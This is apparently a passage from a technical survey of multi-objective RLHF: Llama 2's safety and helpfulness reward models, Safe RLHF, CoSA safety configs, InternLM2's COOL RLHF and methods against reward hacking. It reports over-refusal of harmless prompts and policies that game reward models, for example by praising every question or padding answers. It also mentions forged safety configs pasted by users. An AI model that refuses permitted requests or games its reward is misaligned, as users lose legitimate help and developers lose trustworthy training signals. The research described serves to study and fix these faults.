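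Soon after the release, *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, praised the use of two reward models but pointed to a related weakness, saying that Meta's method needed work where the two strongly disagree. In one of Meta's examples, an explanation of how a Ponzi scheme operates scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its logit is 3.89 without a safety tag and −1.32 with one, so the tag alone determines whether training encourages or discourages the explanation.

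Meta's training was online in the wider sense. Meta gathered new comparisons every week, and before each new round of training it collected some on the latest model's answers. It trained five successive versions of the policy. The early versions learned from the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and Meta later added PPO.

### Over-refusal and the cost of two models

Meta measured over-refusal by training models with between 0% and 100% of its safety data while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. The average helpfulness score stayed level, and the models refused no more than 0.05% of ordinary requests. But on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. One model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and explained that crack is an illegal drug. The experiment varied the data but not the switching rule, so it can't show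 how many refusals the rule caused. The roast example suggests how the rule could contribute, since helpfulness has no direct influence once a prompt has a tag.

Meta also used safety labels to build training data. It placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Applying this method to ordinary prompts caused more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. It kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

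A permanent safety instruction in the system prompt has a similar side effect. On *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Llama 2 fully refused 38% with its standard system prompt and 14% without it.

The second reward model also takes up memory, on top of what PPO already needs for the policy, its starting model and a model that estimates the expected score. If it has 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights alone take 140 gigabytes. It probably adds relatively little computing time, because a reward model reads a finished answer in one pass, while the policy has to write it token by token. Meta reports about 330 seconds per PPO iteration for its 70-billion-parameter model and between 200 and 400 iterations per run, which comes to roughly 18 to 37 hours. It doesn't say how much of this time the reward models take.

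### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm instead of a switch

Meta's rule produces abrupt jumps because it uses only one score at a time. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses both scores for every answer. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asking about the two separately raised agreement between workers from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

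The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. If a is the more harmful answer in a pair and b the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a) · C(a)) − log σ(s(b) · C(b)),

where s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone could not have established.

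Dai and colleagues then trained the policy to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C below a set limit. PPO works on the combined objective

average R − λ · (average C − limit).

The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is under it. Suppose a harmful answer has R = 2 and C = 3, while a refusal has R = −1 and C = −2. Each is scored by R − λC, leaving out the limit because it affects both equally. At λ = 0.5 the harmful answer scores 0.5 and the refusal 0. At λ = 1 the harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal 1. The gap between the scores changes gradually with λ and reverses at λ = 0.6, without the sudden jump at Meta's threshold.

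Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. In each round they sampled new answers, had crowdworkers label them, refitted both models and trained the policy again. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca. Training on single overall preferences from the first round improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less. With GPT-4 as the judge, the moving multiplier also beat all seven fixed weights they tried in its place.

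A limit on average harm does not bound the harm of any single answer. If 99 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

Later work keeps the constraint but simplifies the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It estimates one multiplier on a small calibration set and uses the combined score to guide the model's output. The simplest version, which samples several answers and keeps the best, performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. In principle, a well-chosen fixed weight can achieve much of what Safe RLHF's changing multiplier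 does, and the changing multiplier is a way of finding that weight during training.

### Safety rules in the system prompt

Llama 2 and Safe RLHF both fix the standard of safety during training, so a games studio that needs a violent battle scene gets the same model as a publisher of children's books. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2024) instead makes the standard an input to the policy. Its framework, CoSA, adds a "safety config" to the system prompt that describes in ordinary language what the model may and may not produce. The config for a games studio allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Another, for a publisher of children's books in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcohol.

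The training method, CoSAlign, builds preference pairs in which the better answer depends on the config:

1. Zhang and colleagues grouped the training prompts into eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A GPT-4 classifier assigned categories to each prompt.
2. They paired each prompt with four configs. One allowed no risks, one allowed only some of the prompt's risks, one allowed all of them and more, and one overlapped with them only partly or not at all. Ten templates turned the lists of allowed risks into written rules.
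3. GPT-4o and a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing wrote several answers. The copy received a variety of configs, so that its answers would contain different risks.
4. GPT-4o judged which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the prompt. An answer received 0.1 error points for each allowed risk, 3 for each forbidden risk and 1 for failing to address the prompt.
5. The preferred answer in a pair had to contain no forbidden risk and have fewer error points than the rejected one.

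In one example, a user asks how to steal someone's identity, and the config allows financial crime but not privacy violations. Full instructions contain both risks and get 3.1 penalty points, while a refusal gets 1, so the refusal is preferred. If the config allowed both risks, the instructions would get only 0.2 points and would be preferred instead. The small penalty for allowed risks teaches the model to include them only when the request calls for it.

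This produced 122,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on the preferred answers and then applied DPO, with the config as the system prompt in both stages. The training is offline because other models wrote all the answers beforehand. An online version would need a reward model that also takes the config as input. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents one that takes a written safety config and returns a graded score. Its design lets developers use it inside the RLHF loop.

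### How closely the model followed the rules

The CoSA score multiplies each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer follows the config or −1 if it violates it, then averages the results over the test prompts. A fully helpful answer scores 1 if the config allows it and −1 if the config forbids it, and a refusal scores 0.

Zhang and colleagues built an automatic test with 3,200 prompts and eight configs, three of which involved risks held out of training, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The main baseline put the config and five worked examples in the prompt without further training. Another baseline used an "oracle" filter, in which GPT-4o also replaced every forbidden answer with a refusal. The two middle columns of the table are for configs whose risks appeared in training.

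| Llama 3.1 8B model | CoSA score, familiar risks | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden | CoSA score, new risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, config and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 |
| Supervised-only version, oracle filter | 0.306 | 38.3% | 0.0% | 0.230 |
| Instruct version, first stage of CoSAlign | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 |
| Instruct version, full CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 |

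DPO was essential because the first stage alone taught the model to be helpful but not when to withhold help. The full method also worked on new risks, though less well. It had little effect on general ability, with the average benchmark score falling from 75.2 to 74.3.

Full CoSAlign produced almost three times as many helpful but forbidden answers as the prompting baseline. The CoSA score lets one allowed answer cancel out an equally helpful forbidden one, which is a lenient standard for safety. Based only on the number of answers, the prompting baseline would score higher if a developer weighted each forbidden answer more than about seven times as heavily as each allowed one. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to match GPT-4o's risk judgments.

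CoSApien, the human-written test, is a useful check on this. Red-teaming specialists drafted its five realistic configs, each with 40 prompts, and one human annotator marked the answers. CoSAlign scored 0.597, compared with 0.363 for the supervised-only version with five examples. That version scored 0.580 when human annotation served as the oracle filter, so CoSAlign's lead over it is too small to mean much with 200 prompts and one annotator. CoSAlign still gave helpful but forbidden answers to 8% of the prompts. Its errors were most frequent on prompts that mix an allowed request with a forbidden one, such as a battlefield scene with racist jokes added.

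### Who may set the rule

With a fixed priority, nobody can relax the standard by rewriting a system prompt, and a developer can test one standard thoroughly before release, but some users will find it too strict and others too loose. An adjustable rule can suit both groups. However, CoSAlign deliberately teaches a model to give harmful instructions when the config permits them, as in the identity theft example, so whoever writes the config can make the model give them.

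Zhang and colleagues deal with this by controlling access. Only authorised people, such as a games company's safety experts, may propose a config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and returns an interface with the approved config built in. End users never get direct access to the controllable model. This protects a hosted service, but not a model whose weights are public, because anyone running it can write the system prompt.

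The fixed limits also have to come from the review, because CoSA's configs may permit any combination of the eight risk categories and no category is always forbidden in training. A provider could add fixed limits by training the model to ignore any permission that violates them.

OpenAI describes this kind of layered authority in its Model Spec, which sets out publicly how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications, and users direct the model's work, within those boundaries. A developer's safety label can therefore adjust the model's behaviour but can't remove OpenAI's limits. The Spec describes intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence that the models always comply. Written safety rules can't cover every situation,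 and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also says that models need good judgement where their instructions don't apply.

Layered authority works only if the model can identify who wrote an instruction. A user might paste a false config into a message and claim it comes from the provider. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call their models robust, but the safety benchmarks they cite used a generic system prompt, so the results provide little evidence about forged configs. They recommend adding instruction hierarchy training, which teaches a model to prioritise system prompts over users' messages. Such training does not by itself make a model good at following a detailed safety rule. GPT-4o mini, which they believed had received it, scored no higher on their test with the config in its prompt than without it.

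## InternLM2: one reward model with a prompt for each domain

CoSAlign gives its safety rule to the policy. In InternLM2, a family of open language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, the label goes to the reward model instead, as a system prompt that states which kind of preference applies. The query and the answer to be scored follow the prompt. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, call the method Conditional Online RLHF, or COOL RLHF. It combines a conditional reward model, meant to handle conflicting preferences, with repeated rounds of PPO and repair, meant to limit reward hacking.

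### A system prompt for each kind of preference

Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. Cai and colleagues object that each extra model makes PPO slower and more expensive. Their setup already needs four models of equal size: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a critic that estimates the policy's expected score. Another 20-billion-parameter reward model would add about 40 gigabytes of weights.

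InternLM2's single reward model computes r(x, y, c), where the condition c is an instruction in the system prompt. Suppose a user pastes in a long forum post and asks what it says. A two-sentence answer should score higher than a page of commentary if the system prompt is for summaries, but the page might score higher if it is for article writing. The same parameters produce both rankings, and only the system prompt before the query changes.

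Cai and colleagues started the reward model from a version of InternLM2 already trained to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning. They expected it to follow a system prompt when scoring an answer, much as a chat model does when writing one. They read the score at a special token placed after the answer.

The training data contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs, about 15 times as many as HH-RLHF. They covered dialogue, article writing, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. InternLM, the project that publishes the models, describes the pairs as a mixture of human and AI preferences in English and Chinese. Training used each pair only once to prevent overfitting.

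### The focal ranking loss

A dataset of this size contains many easy pairs, such as a correct solution beside an obviously wrong one. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, these pairs keep pushing the scores apart long after the reward model ranks them correctly. Cai and colleagues reduced their influence with a focal ranking loss, adapted from a method for detecting objects in images:

L = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))^γ · log P

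Here P is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and γ is 2. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, P is below ½, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is unchanged from the ordinary one. If it ranks the pair correctly, the bracket shrinks as P rises.

| P | Ordinary loss | Multiplier | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 1 | 0.916 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.327 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

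The wrongly ranked pair contributes about nine times as much as the easiest pair under the ordinary loss, and more than 200 times as much under the focal loss.

The size of an update depends on the slope of the loss rather than its value. Differentiating the whole formula with respect to the score difference gives slopes of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.012 at the three values of P, compared with 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10 for the ordinary loss. The focal loss produces larger updates than the ordinary loss for pairs the model narrowly ranks correctly, and much smaller ones for pairs it ranks correctly with confidence.

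When annotators disagree, the focal loss has the side effect of making the reward model understate large majorities and exaggerate narrow ones. If 90% of many annotators prefer the first of two answers, the ordinary loss is lowest when P equals 0.9, but the focal loss is lowest at about 0.80. If only 55% prefer the first answer, the focal loss is lowest at about 0.63. The theorem linking pooled comparisons to the Borda count assumes the ordinary loss, so it holds only approximately for a reward model trained with the focal loss.

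Cai and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps each score s between −5 and 5:

−(log(s + 5) + log(5 − s)), multiplied by 0.02

A score of 4 adds 0.02 more to the loss than a score of 0, and a score of 4.9 adds 0.06 more. The penalty grows without limit as the score approaches either end of its range. These amounts are small, but so is the focal loss on an easy pair, so the penalty can keep training from pushing that pair's scores further apart.

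The penalty keeps scores in a fixed range so that developers don't have to readjust PPO each time the reward model changes between rounds of training. Without it, scores might spread out more in one version than in another. The penalty also sets the overall level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. Because it is lowest when a score is zero, it pulls the two scores in a pair towards opposite sides of zero.

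All domains therefore share a range, but a score does not mean the same thing in each. Two terrible poems would tend to receive scores on either side of zero, and so would two excellent proofs.

### What the system prompts added

Cai and colleagues measured the effect of the labels by training the 7-billion-parameter reward model on the mixed data with and without the system prompts. The table shows how often each version preferred the answer the dataset marks as better. The "online" helpfulness data comes from the later rounds of data collection for HH-RLHF.

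| Test data | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpfulness, base | 73.26% | 75.10% | 1.84 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness, online | 64.45% | 66.98% | 2.53 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness, base | 72.48% | 73.19% | 0.71 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.25% | 75.37% | 7.12 |
| Stanford SHP, replies on Reddit | 69.24% | 75.76% | 6.52 |
| PRM800k, mathematics | 72.11% | 77.18% | 5.07 |

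The prompts raised the reward model's scores on all six tests, by an average of four points. Without them, InternLM2's model scored lower than UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, on four tests: the two for helpfulness, the one for summaries and the one for Reddit replies. The prompts put it ahead on all six, although its lead on the base helpfulness data was only 0.08 points.

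UltraRM scored 37.02% on harmlessness, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues also found below-chance harmlessness scores in reward models trained only for helpfulness. InternLM2's reward model avoided this problem even without prompts, so training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was enough without the labels.

Cai and colleagues report one result for each version and don't estimate random variation. On a test of 2,000 pairs, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The 0.71-point gain on harmlessness could easily be noise, but the gains of five to seven points are much less likely to be.

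They do not explain why the gains differ so much, so any explanation is an interpretation. For harmlessness, part of the reason is probably that the purpose of the HH-RLHF prompts is already clear from the prompts themselves.

The prompts may also have had little room to improve accuracy. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained eight reward models on HH-RLHF, using two methods and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged only from 70.3% to 73.6% on harmlessness and from 73.4% to 74.7% on helpfulness. InternLM2's reward model is within that harmlessness range with or without prompts. Disagreement among the annotators probably limits how accurate any model of this size can be.

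The large gain on summaries is harder to explain, because a request for a summary also reveals its domain. When Bai and colleagues added summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, their large reward models did no worse on any of the tasks. Perhaps a request can reveal the task without revealing the standard that annotators applied. Annotators may have rewarded brevity and accuracy in summaries, but fuller answers in much of the other data. A system prompt would make it easier for the model to learn when to switch standards, especially if summaries are a small part of the 2.4 million pairs and the model sees each pair only once.

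The Reddit data, SHP, fits this explanation well. It treats the reply with more votes as the preferred one. The questions look like ordinary requests for advice, so they don't show that Reddit users, rather than paid annotators, will judge the replies. A separate system prompt for SHP would supply that information. For mathematics, a label might make the model give more weight to correctness than to tone.

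If this is right, the system prompts partly identify a dataset and its labelling habits. This would raise accuracy on more data from the same source without necessarily teaching the model a general standard for summaries or advice. A developer could check by changing the prompts used to score summaries. If the model follows the instruction, rewording the prompt should make little difference to the ranking, but using a prompt for another domain should change it.

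A larger reward model might gain less from labels. Bai and colleagues found that mixing two aims harmed small reward models more than large ones, and Cai and colleagues compared the two conditions only at 7 billion parameters.

The reward models that InternLM later released scored well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, even though InternLM left out the system prompts to make the comparison with other models fair. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the better answer in 88.3% of the safety pairs and 92.8% of the reasoning pairs, but in only 66.7% of a set of harder chat comparisons. A reward model trained with prompts can evidently judge many clear cases without them. InternLM published no scores with the prompts included, so the test doesn't show whether they would help most on the hard cases.

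### How the policy learns without seeing the label

During PPO, the reward model receives the system prompt, but the policy, the critic and the frozen copy of the starting model do not. The policy answers the user's query, and the training software then places the system prompt for that query's domain before the query and answer. The reward model scores the combined text.

The policy therefore has to infer the domain from the query, which works as long as each query belongs to one domain. Training can then teach the policy to be brief when asked for a summary and to check its steps when asked for a proof. This setup suits a chatbot whose users do not label their questions.

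The drawback is that nobody can use the labels to steer the finished model. If the earlier Git question counts as coding, it gets the coding prompt whether an expert or a beginner asked it. The reward model still pools experts' and beginners' preferences, and the policy learns one distribution of answers for both groups.

Developers also have to sort the training queries by domain. This is easy for an ordinary coding question, but a question about getting into a locked car could call for either a helpfulness or a harmlessness standard. COOL RLHF trains one reward model on both standards, and the choice of system prompt determines which one applies, as the safety tag did for Llama 2.

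Cai and colleagues ran PPO on about 200,000 queries over about 400 iterations and chose the checkpoints that performed best on validation data. They set the KL penalty's β to 0.01, the same value Meta used for its two smaller Llama 2 models. To stop the policy from losing earlier abilities, they mixed in about half as much pre-training text as PPO data.

Cai and colleagues started the critic from the reward model's weights, without the output layer, and trained it for 50 iterations before updating the policy. This critic had larger errors at first than one started from the supervised model, but after about 20 iterations its errors were consistently smaller and the policy earned higher rewards.

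The InternLM2 Technical Report suggests that the critic's early errors reflect a difference between scoring finished answers and predicting future scores. The lack of a system prompt could also contribute. The reward model had learned to use one, and the critic inherited its weights but had to predict the same scores without it.

The InternLM2 team also chose not to normalise advantages, the differences between each answer's score and the score the critic predicted. Subtracting the critic's estimate removes differences in average score between domains, but not differences in spread. If scores for poems varied by three points and scores for proofs by one, poems would produce larger updates. The fixed range from −5 to 5 limits this imbalance but doesn't eliminate it. Some later systems use separate rewards for each domain.

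### Repairing the reward model between rounds

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of refinement. Between rounds they updated the reward model in two ways, which they call the fast path and the slow path.

The fast path repairs specific faults. As PPO moves the policy towards answers with high scores, flaws in the reward model become easier to see. Suppose that by the end of a round the policy opens every answer by praising the question. The developers would pair these late answers with answers from early in the round, before the habit appeared, and mark the early ones as preferred. Cai and colleagues report that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given pattern.

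Even 100 pairs are only about 0.004% of 2.4 million. The focal loss may help explain why so few can work. The reward model has been giving the late answers higher scores, so it ranks the new pairs wrongly and they keep their full weight, while thousands of easy pairs contribute almost nothing. The faults may also be simple enough for a few examples to define clearly. But Cai and colleagues do not report how often any pattern appeared before and after its repair, so the figure of 20 to 100 comes from their experience, not from a measurement.

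The slow path is meant for general improvement. Professional annotators compare answers from the supervised model, early PPO and late PPO. These comparisons train the reward model to distinguish between good answers, where its scores are least reliable. Because annotation takes time, each round uses only the human comparisons available when it starts, so the reward model may have no human judgements of the current round's answers. This makes the training closer to periodic RLHF than to a system that updates after every batch.

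Later experiments support collecting data over several rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole cycle four times, using a policy with 410 million parameters and smaller reward models. They replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 7 billion parameters so that they could measure how far the training reward departed from the preferences it was meant to represent.

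Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. InternLM2's slow path likewise kept all human comparisons of earlier models' answers. Most methods gained little after the third round, which suggests that stopping after three was reasonable. However, some reward hacking remained after four rounds whatever the design.

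Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the supervised model in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from a policy that had already begun to exploit the reward model often failed, because later rounds couldn't undo the damage. Cai and colleagues describe starting PPO from the supervised model's weights, which would be the safer choice if they did so in every round. The comparison is limited because Wolf and colleagues used much smaller models, an artificial judge and no labels.

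### The chat models before and after RLHF

InternLM2's developers released both the supervised models and the ones trained with COOL RLHF. The table compares them on five tests of chat ability. AlpacaEval and CompassArena give the percentage of comparisons won, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. MT-Bench and AlignBench give a score out of 10 from a model judge. IFEval gives the percentage of instructions followed.

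| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, English | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench, English | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CompassArena, Chinese | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench, Chinese | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval, English | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

Training improved the results on every test in which a model judges quality. The win rate on CompassArena roughly doubled for both model sizes. On AlpacaEval the larger model gained 13.8 points and the smaller one 4.4. Cai and colleagues matched the size of the reward model to that of the policy, so the results do not show whether the larger policy or the larger reward model contributed more to the larger gain. On AlignBench, both models improved in all eight categories, including mathematics and role play.

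IFEval scores fell instead, by 2.6 points for the 7B model and 6.5 points for the 20B model. The test's 541 questions contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing in lower case or including a particular word. When discussing the test, Cai and colleagues quote the supervised models' scores and do not mention the fall.

The reward model's general preference for good answers may explain the loss. It can give a fluent, detailed answer a high score even if the answer breaks one of the user's rules. A system prompt for a whole domain cannot help much, because the rule is specific to the request. Checking each instruction exactly would give the policy a clearer signal.

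Results for other abilities were mixed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 points at both sizes. On CIBench, which tests data analysis with Python tools, the 7B model rose from 39.9 to 48.9 and the 20B model from 46.4 to 55.4. On LongBench's code tasks, which use long inputs, the 7B model fell from 43.5 to 36.4 and the 20B model from 40.4 to 32.6. The smallest model, at 1.8B, lost more general ability. InternLM reports that it fell from 47.1 to 44.1 on MMLU and from 39.7 to 34.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

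We cannot tell from these results how much the labels contributed to the final models. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy with the unlabelled reward model, so they could not measure how a four-point gain in reward accuracy affects the policy after PPO. They also did not compare their single reward model with the set of separate models it was meant to replace. The improvement in chat scores is the combined effect of the 2.4 million pairs, the labels, the repairs and PPO.

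Cai and colleagues' main example of why a conditional reward model is needed was the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but their alignment tests don't measure harmlessness or over-refusal. They also don't report answer lengths, and their AlpacaEval figures are not adjusted for length, so some of the gain may come from longer answers.

### Later methods against reward hacking

The fast path depends on developers noticing a fault after the policy has exploited it. Several later methods look for faults in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to produce bad answers that the reward model likes. This policy earns a reward of

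R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is a second one. The formula applies only if R₁ rates the answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt; otherwise the policy receives a lower reward. Since λ is between 8 and 12, the policy earns most by finding answers that R₁ rates highly and R₂ rates very poorly.

The search found faults that developers might not have thought to look for. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. Another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the error in 79% to 100% of test cases, depending on the reward model.

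Bukharin and colleagues then paired these answers with ordinary good ones, added about 1,000 pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the standard one. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the bad answers were too similar. InternLM2's practice of using a few dozen pairs for each fault fits this finding.

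With the automated search, the whole process takes about three times as much computing as standard RLHF, and the search misses any fault that both reward models share. The fast path needs less computing and finds faults that the real policy exploits, but only after a round of training has rewarded them.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for good answers that a reward model underrated and bad answers that it overrated. To produce the good answers, they took a policy that normally writes good answers and, among its most likely next tokens, favoured those that lowered the reward score. To produce the bad answers, they took a policy trained on reversed preferences and favoured likely tokens that raised the score. Adding the resulting pairs to the training data made the reward model less sensitive, on average, to padding, repetition and misspelling,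 and did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

The search for underrated answers finds errors that the fast path can miss. During training, a policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, which makes those errors visible. But it moves away from good answers with low scores, so developers who compare early and late outputs may never see them.

Pathmanathan and Huang altered only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, which they consider the most influential. InternLM2's focal loss gives these easy pairs almost no weight. The two approaches are compatible, because an altered pair enters the new data only if the reward model ranks it wrongly, and the focal loss would give such a pair full weight.

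Some evidence also supports small, targeted repairs outside language models. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025) started with a flawed, hand-written reward and used preferences to learn a correction to it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

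Baldo and colleagues tested the idea behind the fast path most directly. In their experiments on clinical counselling, they had already identified 20 habits that their policy had learned from the reward model. They paired high-scoring answers that showed none of these habits with answers to the same prompts that showed at least one. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs, an average of 750 per habit, to the original set of about 30,000.

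The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before, at 78.61% compared with 78.48%. But when Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on it, the score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned mostly different habits. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues, who claim only that a repair works against the pattern it targets. But it suggests that the policy will learn another pattern in the next round of training, and we can't predict from three rounds of repairs what a fourth would reveal.

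Baldo and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training instead. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then write a new penalty for one of them. A second, smaller model checks every answer against the current list of penalties. Each penalty that applies reduces the answer's reward by 0.5, so an answer with a score of 1.2 and three penalties ends up with −0.3.

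With these penalties, the final score rose from 3.37 to 3.80 on the counselling benchmark and from 54.8 to 60.5 on the writing benchmark. The policies' peak scores were also higher than with the reward model alone. Unlike the fast path, this method can respond within a round and doesn't require developers to retrain the reward model. However, it can only react to habits that have already appeared, and checking every answer takes extra computing.

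Miao and colleagues detect suspicious answers without describing the fault in words. Their reward model compresses each answer into a small set of numbers that should keep only information relevant to human preferences. Answers from the supervised model form a cluster in this space, and answers that exploit the reward model tend to fall far outside it. Training subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with an answer's distance from the cluster. Developers can also track the share of answers far outside the cluster and stop training when it rises sharply.

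GPT-4 compared a Llama 2 policy trained with this distance penalty against one trained by the same method without it. The policy with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The larger benefit on harmlessness fits Miao and colleagues' finding that reward hacking is more common on those prompts, often as excessive caution. InternLM2's alignment tests did not cover harmlessness.

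A distance penalty may miss some of the habits that Baldo and colleagues found. For example, opening with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies do it, which is hard to detect by checking answers individually.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a "hacker" policy to search for answers that exploit a frozen reward model, and trains an "auditor" to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the auditor then reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. This avoids retraining the reward model, but it depends on the auditor recognising exploits that the hacker did not find.

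It is unclear how well these repairs would work in a reward model with a system prompt for each domain. Baldo and colleagues trained on one task at a time and expect more complex forms of reward hacking when a policy trains on several. Each repair in a conditional reward model is also tied to a label, so if developers add 50 pairs against empty praise under the dialogue prompt, the model may learn to give praise lower scores everywhere, or only in dialogue. Cai and colleagues do not report whether their repairs carried over from one system prompt to another.

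## Multi-Objective Online DPO: weights written into the model's prompt

InternLM2 uses its labels only in the reward model, whereas Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO) puts the condition in the policy's prompt as a set of weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Whoever runs the model can change the weights with every request. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind (*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, 2025) so that one policy could cover trade-offs that would otherwise each need a separate training run.

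### One training step

MO-ODPO uses one reward model for each objective, and none of them receives the weights. A training step on a prompt x goes as follows:

1. The training software draws a random set of weights that add up to 1 and rounds them to one decimal place. With two objectives there are eleven possible settings, from 0.0/1.0 to 1.0/0.0.
2. It writes the weights before the prompt as a short system instruction, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
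3. The current policy writes two answers to this combined text.
4. Each reward model scores both answers, with only the original prompt as context.
5. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one.
6. The DPO loss updates the policy on this pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

Suppose the first answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, while the second scores 0.4 and 0.9.

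| Helpfulness / harmlessness weights | Total for first answer | Total for second answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | First |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | First |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Second |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.80 | Second |

The ranking of the two answers reverses at a helpfulness weight of about 0.58. The same pair pushes the policy in opposite directions on either side of this weight, so the policy has to use the weights in its prompt to keep the loss low. In the earlier notation, the combined reward r(x, y, c) is the weighted sum of the separate scores, so it depends on the condition c even though no single reward model does.

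DPO uses only the order of the two totals. A lead of 0.62 to 0.60 produces the same training pair as a lead of 0.76 to 0.50, so small errors in the reward models matter most near the crossing point.

The weighted sum also depends on the scale of each score. Gupta and colleagues rescaled all the scores to roughly 0 to 1. If a developer halved both helpfulness scores in the example, the crossing point would move from 0.58 to 0.74. A user who asked for a helpfulness weight of 0.7 would then get a policy trained to prefer the other answer.

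Because the reward models are separate, developers can train each one on its own dataset. Some earlier DPO-based methods instead need a label for every objective on every answer, which developers rarely have.

### Other ways to make a model steerable

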